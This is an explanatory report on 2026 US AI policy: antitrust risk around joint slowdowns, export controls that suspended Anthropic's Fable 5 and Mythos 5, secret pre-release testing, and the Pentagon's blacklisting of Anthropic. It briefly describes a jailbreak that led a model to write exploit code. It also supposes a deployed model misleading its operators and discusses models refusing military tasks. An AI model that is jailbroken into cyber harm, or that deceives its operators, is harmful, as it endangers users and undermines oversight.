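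The day after the filing, the companies had not commented, and the nationwide class was still only a proposal. Successful private plaintiffs in antitrust cases receive three times their damages. If a court found that a slowdown had made 10 million subscribers overpay by $1 a month for a year, the labs would owe $360 million, triple the $120 million in damages. Even a weak case may make the labs' lawyers wary of the meetings that a real agreement would need.

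Amodei anticipated this problem in his essay, where he asked the government to mediate between the labs or at least to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI would welcome a federal framework with consistent safety requirements, but that the work needn't wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation. Altman is right about embedded evaluators, which each lab can admit on its own, and largely right about safety standards. But Amodei's caution seems justified for a joint limit on speed.

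An antitrust waiver would protect labs from private lawsuits only if it came from a statute. If the Justice Department promised not to sue, the labs' subscribers still could. One precedent is the Defense Production Act, which gives competitors an antitrust defence when they act under a government-sponsored voluntary agreement. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used it in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic.

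Antitrust experts are generally wary of special exemptions for an industry. Regulators could instead publish guidance on what they would allow, which could make labs more comfortable with common tests and shared evaluators. It would do less to reassure them about a joint limit on the pace of AI development, because guidance doesn't bind the courts.

### Would a slowdown protect the leading labs?

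Nick Rowley, the plaintiffs' lead lawyer, calls the alleged deal one of several possible "private self-serving agreements". Breakthrough Journal mentions a related suspicion that the labs want to slow down because they have spent enormous sums on a race that none of them can win. Critics can also point to Amodei's essay, where he writes that coordinated pacing would buy time for safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage", as one would expect an incumbent to want.

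The labs' best reply is that they have supported restrictions that could hurt them. Amodei has suggested an agency that could test frontier models and halt a dangerous release, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Such an agency could block Anthropic's own models. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei also points to the delay of Mythos from February to June, which Amodei thinks likely used up much of a lead of several months. That was a sacrifice, but Anthropic made it alone. In a joint slowdown, each lab would know that its main rivals were waiting too, so the Mythos delay doesn't show whether slowing down together would also be a sacrifice.

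Who gains depends on whom the agreement binds. Suppose the four American labs stopped for six weeks while Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi, kept going at the leaders' old pace. Moonshot's gap with the leaders, which Raschka estimates at 93 days, would shrink to 51 days, which would hurt the incumbents. A rule that made every newcomer host evaluators and pass tests designed by the four labs would help the incumbents, because Google can afford to comply much more easily than a start-up can.

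An agreement that limited only frontier labs and left smaller companies free to catch up would be harder to dismiss as a cartel. Critics could still object that the leading labs would profit by spending less on the race. The labs could answer that objection by shifting the chips they take off capability research to safety work and letting their evaluators confirm the shift.

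## How can the US government block, delay or shape a model's release?

The US government can make a lab hold back a model even if the lab's rivals haven't agreed to anything. Within hours of receiving a letter from the Commerce Department on June 12, 2026, Anthropic withdrew its two newest models from all customers worldwide. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited a new model to about 20 companies because the White House asked it to. No federal law requires a lab to get approval before releasing a model, so officials used an export law with Anthropic and a request with OpenAI.

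### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on June 9. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was meant for a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. Before the launch, American and British government testers, private firms and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours looking for jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), none of them had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities.

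Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports a narrower finding by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The researchers got Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon's chief executive passed the finding to the administration, according to Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026).

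Accounts differ on what happened next. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or pull the model, and that Anthropic refused. Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in that code.

The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. Commerce barred the company from giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model, in the US or abroad. The order allowed Americans to keep using both models, but it took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut the models off for everyone. Its older models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

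Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models and found that less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, down to Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but the government had also seen the report and could repeat the tests. On this evidence, the jailbreak itself added little danger. Officials may have worried more that a worse one might follow, since this one had reached them within three days of the launch.

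Two weeks of talks followed. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reported that Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown met Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, while Amodei stayed in the background to reduce friction. Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged harmless coding work more often. Anthropic says the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, judged both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

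On June 26, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, therefore came back first. This makes sense if the government cared most about who was using the model, because Mythos 5 had few customers and Anthropic knew who they were.

Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to his letter, which The Indian Express (2026) quoted from Reuters, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models and address them, tell the government about malicious activity, and work with it on protocols, standards and releases for "Mythos, Fable, and future models". *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that Commerce kept the right to require a licence again if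 Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed.

Anthropic gave more detail about its side of the bargain. Government testers will get early access to any model that significantly advances abilities that matter to national security, and to that model's safeguards, and Anthropic staff will work alongside them. The company also promised to report serious jailbreaks quickly and to provide a share of its computing power for government testing and research. A dispute about one jailbreak thus gave the government a continuing role in Anthropic's releases. Lutnick's letter gave the government no formal veto, but Commerce can threaten a second order, and the word "circumstances" could cover almost anything.

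### The request to OpenAI

OpenAI showed GPT-5.6 to the government for a month before launching it. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI expected it might have to release the model in stages, but did not expect officials to approve each customer. The request for a restricted release came from the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director and Office of Science and Technology Policy, according to Quartz (2026). On June 26, the day Mythos 5 became partly available again, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies.

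OpenAI called its restriction voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's, as Fortune (2026) pointed out. But OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that this kind of process shouldn't become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from users and from the people who defend computer systems. The company agreed to the restriction because it thought this was the best way to get to a broad release within weeks. Altman had discussed the model with Lutnick two days before the launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

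Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants this power to come from a statute and to be based on technical facts. It warned that if the government withdrew every model with a narrow jailbreak, no frontier lab could release a model, because no lab knows how to prevent all such jailbreaks.

The request hurt OpenAI less than the order hurt Anthropic, because no customer lost a tool that was already in use. The lesson may be that a restriction before launch does a lab less harm than a recall after it. OpenAI's early cooperation with the government is a less likely explanation, since Anthropic had cooperated too. CEPA, a foreign-policy think tank, notes that both the US and the UK had reviewed Fable 5 before its release. OpenAI also knew what had just happened to Anthropic, which would make any lab think hard before refusing a request.

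### How an export law reached a chatbot

Commerce relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the regulations under it. These cover physical goods and "technology", which includes information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. Under the deemed-export rule, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreign person inside the US is treated as exporting it to that person's home country. For example, showing controlled chip designs to a Chinese engineer in California counts as sending the designs to China. The rule doesn't treat US citizens or permanent residents as foreign persons.

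Changing these regulations in public takes time, but Commerce can instead send one company a confidential "is informed" letter requiring it to get a licence for a certain kind of transaction. It has done so fairly often for sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). Those letters usually concerned particular buyers. The June letter covered every foreign national and was the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model, as Rozenshtein explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026).

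The legal basis for export controls is strongest for model weights, which are clearly technology. A foreign engineer who handles the weights directly probably receives an export. Customers are a harder case because they send prompts to Anthropic's servers and get answers back, but never receive the weights.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that access to Fable is probably not an export. Commerce has previously said that potential access to technology alone doesn't count as receiving it, and has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export regulations. Commerce's best reply would be that customers can extract a model's abilities through distillation. But engineers can similarly sometimes work out a program's source code from the version a computer runs, and the deemed-export rule expressly exempts that version. The provision Commerce cited also concerns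 military intelligence in certain countries, such as China and Russia, so it is an odd basis for a ban on Canadians and Germans.

Rozenshtein, by contrast, finds the government's legal framework at least plausible, because a model's answers might be controlled technology if they helped someone build tools for cyberattacks. *Harvard Law Review* objects that the letter named whole models and no particular answers. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use of controlled technology. Rozenshtein reads this as a sign that existing law doesn't clearly cover remote use.

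A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on June 23, and Commerce lifted it a week later. A lab that thinks such an order is illegal would still be wise to obey it while contesting it, because wilful violations of export controls can bring up to 20 years in prison. Most of the damage from the order would therefore happen before a judge ruled.

A lab also can't count on overturning the part of a rule that affects its own staff. Albergotti (2026) argued in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* that if the government applied the same rule to every lab, developing frontier models might become unprofitable or even illegal, because so many foreigners work on them. Rozenshtein adds that a control on weights could lock out some of the researchers a lab needs to fix the problem.

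### What binds a lab and what depends on goodwill

The government has several other ways to influence a release, and most of them rely on consent:

| Lever | State in early December 2026 | Effect on a release | If a lab refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export-control letter | Lifted for Anthropic, but Commerce can send another | Can end access within hours | Fines or prison |
| August testing framework | Agreed with the large labs | Review of up to 30 days | No stated penalty |
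| CAISI agreements | Five companies take part | Test results, but no veto | No stated penalty |
| September accord | First deadlines on December 31 | Audits of a lab's controls | No stated penalty |
| Federal Trade Commission inquiry | Open | Can expose or punish deceptive claims | Court enforcement |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Public safety policies and incident reports | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |

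The table understates the effect of the voluntary measures. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (2026) suggests that taking part in the testing framework may be close to mandatory in practice, because a lab that stays out risks damage to its reputation and closer national-security scrutiny. After June, such a lab also has to consider that it might receive an export letter.

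### The testing framework nobody has published

President Trump had ordered the framework on June 2, ten days before the letter to Anthropic, in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Under this executive order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models have cyber capabilities advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. An earlier plan proposed 90 days. The order also rules out using this process to create a mandatory licence. A critic in Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* therefore complained that the administration had bypassed its own order and used the least accountable tool it had.

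*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the White House finished the framework in early August and that the companies it invited to a meeting on August 4 agreed to it. The White House had still not published the text by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The threshold for covered models is classified, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

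Most public knowledge of the framework's contents comes from anonymous sources in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). It covers only closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national-security risks, and it doesn't clearly define either condition. During the review, labs would store the model in a high-security environment, limit their employees' access and keep detailed logs of who uses it.

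The limit on employees' access to a model could matter more than the delay to its release. A delay does little to slow a lab's research, but automated AI research slows if researchers lose access to the model. An export-control letter can have a similar effect by cutting off access for a lab's foreign staff. But officials encouraged labs to hand over models that are nearly ready for release, and staff may have been using them for months by then.

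Excluding open-weight models from review also helps their developers compete with the closed labs. Raschka estimated that the closed labs have a 93-day lead. A 30-day review would shorten that lead by almost a third for customers, because developers of open-weight models could publish without waiting. If all the closed labs face the same review, it doesn't put any of them at a disadvantage to the others. The government can therefore impose a common delay, whereas the labs might break antitrust law if they agreed on one themselves.

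### The testers

CAISI knows more about testing frontier models than any other part of the government. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and renegotiated older ones with OpenAI and Anthropic. It had completed more than 40 assessments by then, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called the agreements a sharp change for a White House that had put speed first. Developers often give CAISI versions with weaker safeguards or none so that its staff can see what the models can do, according to News Ghana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*.

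The centre's position is weak. It has no permanent basis in law, and by May Congress had not passed any of the proposals to give it one. The administration pushed out one director within days of hiring him in April, reportedly because of his ties to Anthropic, and his successor resigned after a few months. According to América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, a Spanish version of an AP report, the centre was recently renamed CAISSI, replacing "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence". It was also asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politics could now influence its findings, while others hope being closer to the president will bring it more money.

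The centre could use the money, since it gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. Two OpenAI researchers who each used $23,000 worth of AI agents a day, the 90th-percentile figure for October, would use more than the centre's entire annual budget in 250 working days. In August, members of Congress began asking why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing its safety reports. The public can't learn much from the centre's tests if the results stay secret, though a lab can still learn a lot.

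### Self-policing, with subpoenas

Trump has rejected the case for slowing down AI development. He dismisses the idea that AI could take over the world and says the US can't let China take the lead, according to *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik that quotes a White House statement. His administration has nonetheless restricted two frontier labs' models. This is consistent with his view, because the June restrictions limited who could use a finished model and did not limit how fast a lab could build the next one.

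The September accord follows the same approach. Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Nvidia promised to monitor their models during training and use, to have an internal team check that the monitoring works, to hire outside auditors, and to let an independent board committee enforce any repairs. Trump praised "tremendous self-policing" and called the deal "morally binding", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). The accord has no formal means of enforcement.

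The companies made their promises more definite at a meeting on December 3. They agreed to hire an outside auditor and publish a timetable for their technical controls by December 31, and to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027. A new interagency group, the Super Intelligence Force, is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of its creation on October 4, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Once these deadlines pass, outsiders will know whether self-policing has produced anything they can check.

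The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can act without the labs' consent. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has opened an investigation into several AI companies over possible unfair or deceptive practices. CBS News reported in October that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, and Axios reported later that month that the FTC was also demanding testimony from Anthropic's executives. Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

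The FTC can't approve or reject a model before release. But a lab that promises certain safeguards and doesn't provide them may be deceiving its customers, so an FTC inquiry could give voluntary safety commitments some legal force. It could also lead lawyers to advise labs to make vaguer promises. A lab that wants to keep its commitments precise should therefore make sure it can prove it kept them.

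State laws also bind AI developers. California's SB 53 requires the largest ones to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents, but it doesn't let the state stop a release. Its maximum fine of $1 million is small for companies of this size. Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by August, which is about $1 million every eight minutes.

The administration wants to weaken such laws. An earlier executive order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI rules in court, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* (2026). A president can't repeal a state law by order, so the task force has to persuade judges. Congress could override the states directly, but a bill to do this for three years, in return for light federal rules, has stalled in the House, according to the trade website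 Enterprise DNA (2026). Labs have to obey the state laws unless a court blocks them or Congress overrides them.

### Amodei's proposal and the charge of regulatory capture

Two days before the letter arrived, Amodei had published an essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, asking for a federal power to stop releases. According to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, qualified third parties would have to test frontier models for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could bring the other dangers sooner. If the tests revealed unacceptable risks, the government could "block or deter deployment". He also wanted protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

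This would cover far more than the June executive order, which measures only cyber capabilities. But a power to block deployment may not stop a lab from using a dangerous model internally, and the dangers of loss of control and automated research can both begin inside the lab.

Critics suspect regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. Ferguson has warned that AI companies could use safety concerns to lobby for regulations that act as a "moat" against competitors. The concern is reasonable, because testing a model doesn't cost less for a smaller company. If the required tests cost $20 million, they would take 0.03% of revenue at a lab with $65 billion in revenue, but 10% at a start-up with $200 million.

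A law could avoid much of this by applying only to the most capable models, or by having the government pay for tests of small developers' models. It might even help newcomers compared with the current arrangement, because a start-up can prepare for a demanding test if the test is published. The August framework is secret, and Stan (2026) points out in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that only the big companies have read it. A coalition from both left and right wants the White House to publish it, and federal agencies face a lawsuit over the secrecy, as Hale reported in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (2026).

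Albergotti thinks Anthropic bears some responsibility for the overreaction, because it had told the world that Mythos was too dangerous to release and had lobbied harder than anyone for the government to take such dangers seriously. Anthropic can fairly answer that it had asked for a transparent process, not a confidential letter. But its proposal might not have prevented the letter. Unless Congress also limited the use of export controls against models, Commerce could still use them to withdraw a model that had just passed every test.

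### What a lab can prepare

Giving government testers early access is worthwhile because they can find problems while those are still easy to fix, although it didn't protect Fable 5. Labs should give testers the safeguards along with the model, because the dispute in June was about the safeguards. They should also ask for written findings, since Anthropic had to defend itself against a concern that the letter didn't describe.

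An agreed scale for the severity of jailbreaks would also help, and Anthropic is working on one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would measure how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attacker needs, and how easily others could discover it. Anthropic hopes the scale will let labs and governments discuss risks in the same terms.

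Amazon's technique shows why such a scale won't settle every argument. Anthropic says the technique added nothing to what weaker models could do, which suggests a low score. But if it consisted of asking the model to fix some code, it took little effort and was easy to discover, which suggests a high score. The government would have to accept how the scale weights each measure, and it would be better to agree on this before the next dispute.

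A staged release limits the damage if officials object. A lab can start with a few hundred customers whose identities it has checked, then open the model to everyone once outside researchers have had time to attack the safeguards. If the government steps in during the first stage, far fewer people lose access, and those customers may get it back sooner, as Mythos 5's customers did. The lab gives up some early revenue, and a rival may launch in the meantime.

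Anthropic could have kept Fable 5 running for Americans and permanent residents if it had been able to separate them from other users. Checking passports at sign-up would not have been enough. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warns that a company's foreign employees may reach a model indirectly, through internal tools, software agents or any system that sends requests to it automatically. The lab would therefore need its business customers to control access too.

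Such controls might also make orders more frequent, because officials might see less harm in issuing one if a lab could cut off only foreign users overnight. In June, a rule about foreigners led to a worldwide shutdown, which gave the government a reason to settle quickly. A lab can still build the controls for its riskiest models, where it already checks customers, without requiring identity documents from everyone who uses a model for everyday tasks.

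The lab needs a separate plan for its own staff. Enough US citizens and permanent residents should be able to run its monitoring, repair its safeguards and respond to attacks if a government order cuts off their other colleagues overnight. Otherwise, an order meant to improve security could leave fewer people monitoring a dangerous model.

Finally, a lab should be able to withdraw any model within hours and still serve its customers. It can keep an older model ready as a replacement, tell customers in advance which one it is, and let them test their systems on it. It should also know which of its internal tools depend on the new model, particularly those that monitor other AI systems, and rehearse the switch. This preparation is useful even if the government never sends another letter, because the lab may itself discover that a model is unsafe.

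## Who controls a model when the lab and the government disagree?

The June letter stopped Anthropic from supplying its newest models to foreigners. Three months earlier, the Defense Department had blacklisted the company for refusing to supply Claude on the government's terms. One federal court has since struck down most of the blacklisting and another has upheld the rest, so a lab can't yet predict what will happen if it refuses a government demand.

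### Two limits and a deadline

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms let the department use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and support offensive cyber operations. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons pick and attack targets without a human decision. The department gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance while these limits were in force, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

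That autumn, the department wanted Claude on its GenAI.mil platform and told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. It thought Claude was too unreliable for lethal autonomous weapons, given the consequences of a mistake. It also argued that existing law was not written to address the surveillance that AI makes possible. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

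A military operation overseas added to the distrust. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) uses media reports in the court record to identify it as the January capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. According to the department, an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in the operation while talking to a software vendor. Officials then doubted they could count on Claude in the middle of a mission, although Amodei told them Anthropic did not object to that use.

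Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause. If it refused, he threatened to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk or to use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. The designation is a finding that a supplier endangers government systems, and it allows the government to exclude that supplier's products. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, later pointed out that the threats contradict each other, because one treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treats it as essential.

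Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". The formal designations followed on March 3 under two laws, 10 U.S.C. 3252 and 41 U.S.C. 4713. On March 4 the department's chief negotiator, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and said he thought they were "very close".

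### What refusal cost, and what rivals accepted

The contract itself was small. At most it brought in $100 million a year, which is about 0.15% of Anthropic's annualised revenue in August.

Hegseth's wider ban was far more dangerous to Anthropic. Taken literally, it would have made Amazon, which sells cloud computing to the military, choose between that business and Anthropic. The government has since conceded that no statute allows such a boycott. Before a court blocked the ban, more than 100 business customers asked Anthropic how it would affect them, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that all the measures together could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars".

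By October, Anthropic was saying that the blacklisting had cost it billions in lost business, CNA reported. The appeals court was sceptical about the damage to Anthropic's reputation, because the company's valuation had reportedly risen above $900 billion since the ban. Both could be right, since fast growth elsewhere can hide a lot of lost sales. But a smaller lab, or one with flat sales, might not have survived long enough to win in court.

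OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal within hours of the break. It said it had accepted use for "all lawful purposes" but ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. The contract tied those limits largely to existing law and department policy. OpenAI said the contract fixed those rules as they stood at signing, so that a later change in the law wouldn't loosen them. OpenAI also kept control of its safety systems. Axios had reported a few days earlier that xAI had accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified work.

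In a memo to his staff, Amodei called OpenAI's safety arrangements "safety theater". That is too harsh if the contract does freeze the current rules, because it would then restrict a later government that wants to change them. But Anthropic wanted to forbid some things that the law now allows, and a contract built on current law can't do that. Anthropic's refusal made the dispute public, but it didn't deny the military a capable model, because another lab was ready to supply one.

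### Two laws, two rulings

Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court, and the outcome turned largely on how Congress had worded the two laws:

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, add malicious functions or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, add malicious functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
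| Ruling | Struck down on August 27 | Upheld 2–1 on September 25 |
| Position in late November 2026 | Permanent injunction against the government | The department can exclude Claude from its systems and from contractors' work for it |

Judge Lin accepted that the department could choose any supplier, but she found the punishment illegal. In her view, section 3252 is about covert sabotage, such as planting malicious code, and doesn't apply to a company that openly insists on a contract term. The department had also violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process by giving Anthropic no chance to respond beforehand.

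She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism. Michael's four-page memo, the only analysis behind the designation, cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government's other conduct didn't suggest that it feared sabotage. It kept negotiating with Anthropic after the designation, and by April it was discussing how to work with the company on its new Mythos model.

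The appeals court in Washington had shown more deference to the government from the start. In April it refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while the case went on. According to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage military technology during a war.

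Its September ruling depends on the meaning of "manipulate". Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, reasoned that Anthropic manipulates how Claude works by training it to refuse certain tasks, and that section 4713 covers this regardless of motive. He had no doubt that Anthropic acted "with noble intentions", RedState reported. The majority also found that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its advocacy. The department had skipped a procedure the law requires before an exclusion, but the majority called the error harmless, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.

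The two courts drew opposite conclusions about motive from much the same events. Lin's reading better fits the measures she struck down, because a worry about military software can't explain why Trump banned Claude from agencies with no role in national security. The contract dispute is enough to explain the narrower exclusion from defence work, even if officials were also angry about the publicity.

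Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "otherwise manipulate" should cover only deceptive or subversive acts because it comes at the end of a list that includes sabotage and malicious functions. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor must "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat" (MeriTalk, *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*).

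On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that covers practically every government contractor. The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed pro-government rulings. Three cases in eight years are thin evidence, and appeals courts rarely grant such requests.

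### Why the power to alter a model counted as a risk

Once the department has installed a Claude model, Anthropic can't see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. To change anything, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the department tests before deciding whether to use it. Michael's memo had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a battle, but the government eventually dropped the claim that Anthropic could interfere after deployment (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026).

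The majority therefore placed the risk earlier, in training. Katsas wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", so the department could reasonably worry that a critical defence system might "fail to engage". His evidence was that Claude had refused some requests from researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, and that Anthropic and the department had disagreed about whether the company's terms allowed a particular overseas operation.

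Neither is much evidence of how Claude would behave in a military system. The disease researchers were using the ordinary commercial model rather than Claude Gov, the version for national-security users, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. But the judges asked only whether the Defense Department's fear was reasonable, and they resolved any ambiguity in the law in the government's favour, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

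The department can test each model before using it, but testing can't show that a model will never refuse in a situation nobody thought to try. Safety researchers have the same problem when they look for hidden misalignment. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that at the hearing in May, Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" and Katsas worried that the model was still unpredictable.

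That worry applies to every lab, though. In the California case the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. Anthropic differed from other labs because it had openly said what it would not allow. A rival with a less reliable model could avoid designation by promising to allow everything, which gives labs a reason to keep quiet about their models' limits. The ruling could also apply to ordinary software. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* gives the example of a provider that can cut off customers who don't pay.

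Labs also retrain models to fix them. Suppose Anthropic discovered that a version of Claude in military use was misleading its operators. Anthropic would need to replace it with a version that behaved differently, but a department that suspected the company of secretly adding new restrictions might well hesitate to install it. The lab and the government both need a way to show what has changed between versions.

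### Should a supplier have a veto?

The government's best argument is that voters can't remove Amodei as they can a president, and that a general shouldn't have to wonder what a software company will permit. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. If every supplier had its own list of forbidden uses, nobody could plan an operation around their products. Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers would never hold "any veto power" over the department.

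Anthropic accepted that the government makes military decisions. It claimed the narrower right to decline work it thought unsafe or wrong, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. A developer also knows things about its model's failures that a buyer doesn't. "Lawful" can be a weak limit too, since government lawyers often decide in secret what is lawful, long before a judge considers the question. For example, US agencies have bought Americans' location data from brokers without a warrant, and a capable model could turn millions of such records into individual profiles.

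These principles don't conflict if the government can buy elsewhere and the lab can walk away. The department argues that cancelling its own contract wouldn't remove Claude from its other suppliers' products. This is a real problem, though Lin noted that it didn't appear in the original memo and that ordinary procurement rules already let the government exclude subcontractors. The appeals court accepted that the department could make a "clean break" instead of reviewing Claude's uses system by system.

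Anthropic had far more outside support than the government did. The appeals court's docket lists briefs supporting Anthropic from former military leaders, 149 former judges, civil-liberties groups, technology trade associations, and employees of OpenAI and Google. It lists one supporting the government, from a senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute. Many of Anthropic's supporters have a stake in the case because they also sell to the government and don't want the same treatment, but that doesn't make their arguments wrong.

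A company that can refuse the military and a government that can force the company to comply both have a great deal of power. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar point out that anyone who seizes power illegally has so far needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and that obedient AI systems could replace them. A model that refuses clearly illegal orders would preserve some of the protection that comes from soldiers and officials being able to refuse. But if the company alone decides what the model refuses, its executives could abuse that control.

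### From buying models to owning them

Hegseth's second threat, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude, would have been the mildest of several ways in which the government could take control of a lab. Nobody has tried any of them on a frontier lab in full, so the effects below are estimates:

| Form of control | Safety | Speed | Security | Concentration of power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act order | Could require tests or remove limits on use | Slower research if government work takes its chips | Little change | The president gets the model without the lab's consent |
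| Soft nationalisation | Depends on officials' priorities | More money, slower hiring | Better | Officials gain influence that outsiders can't easily see |
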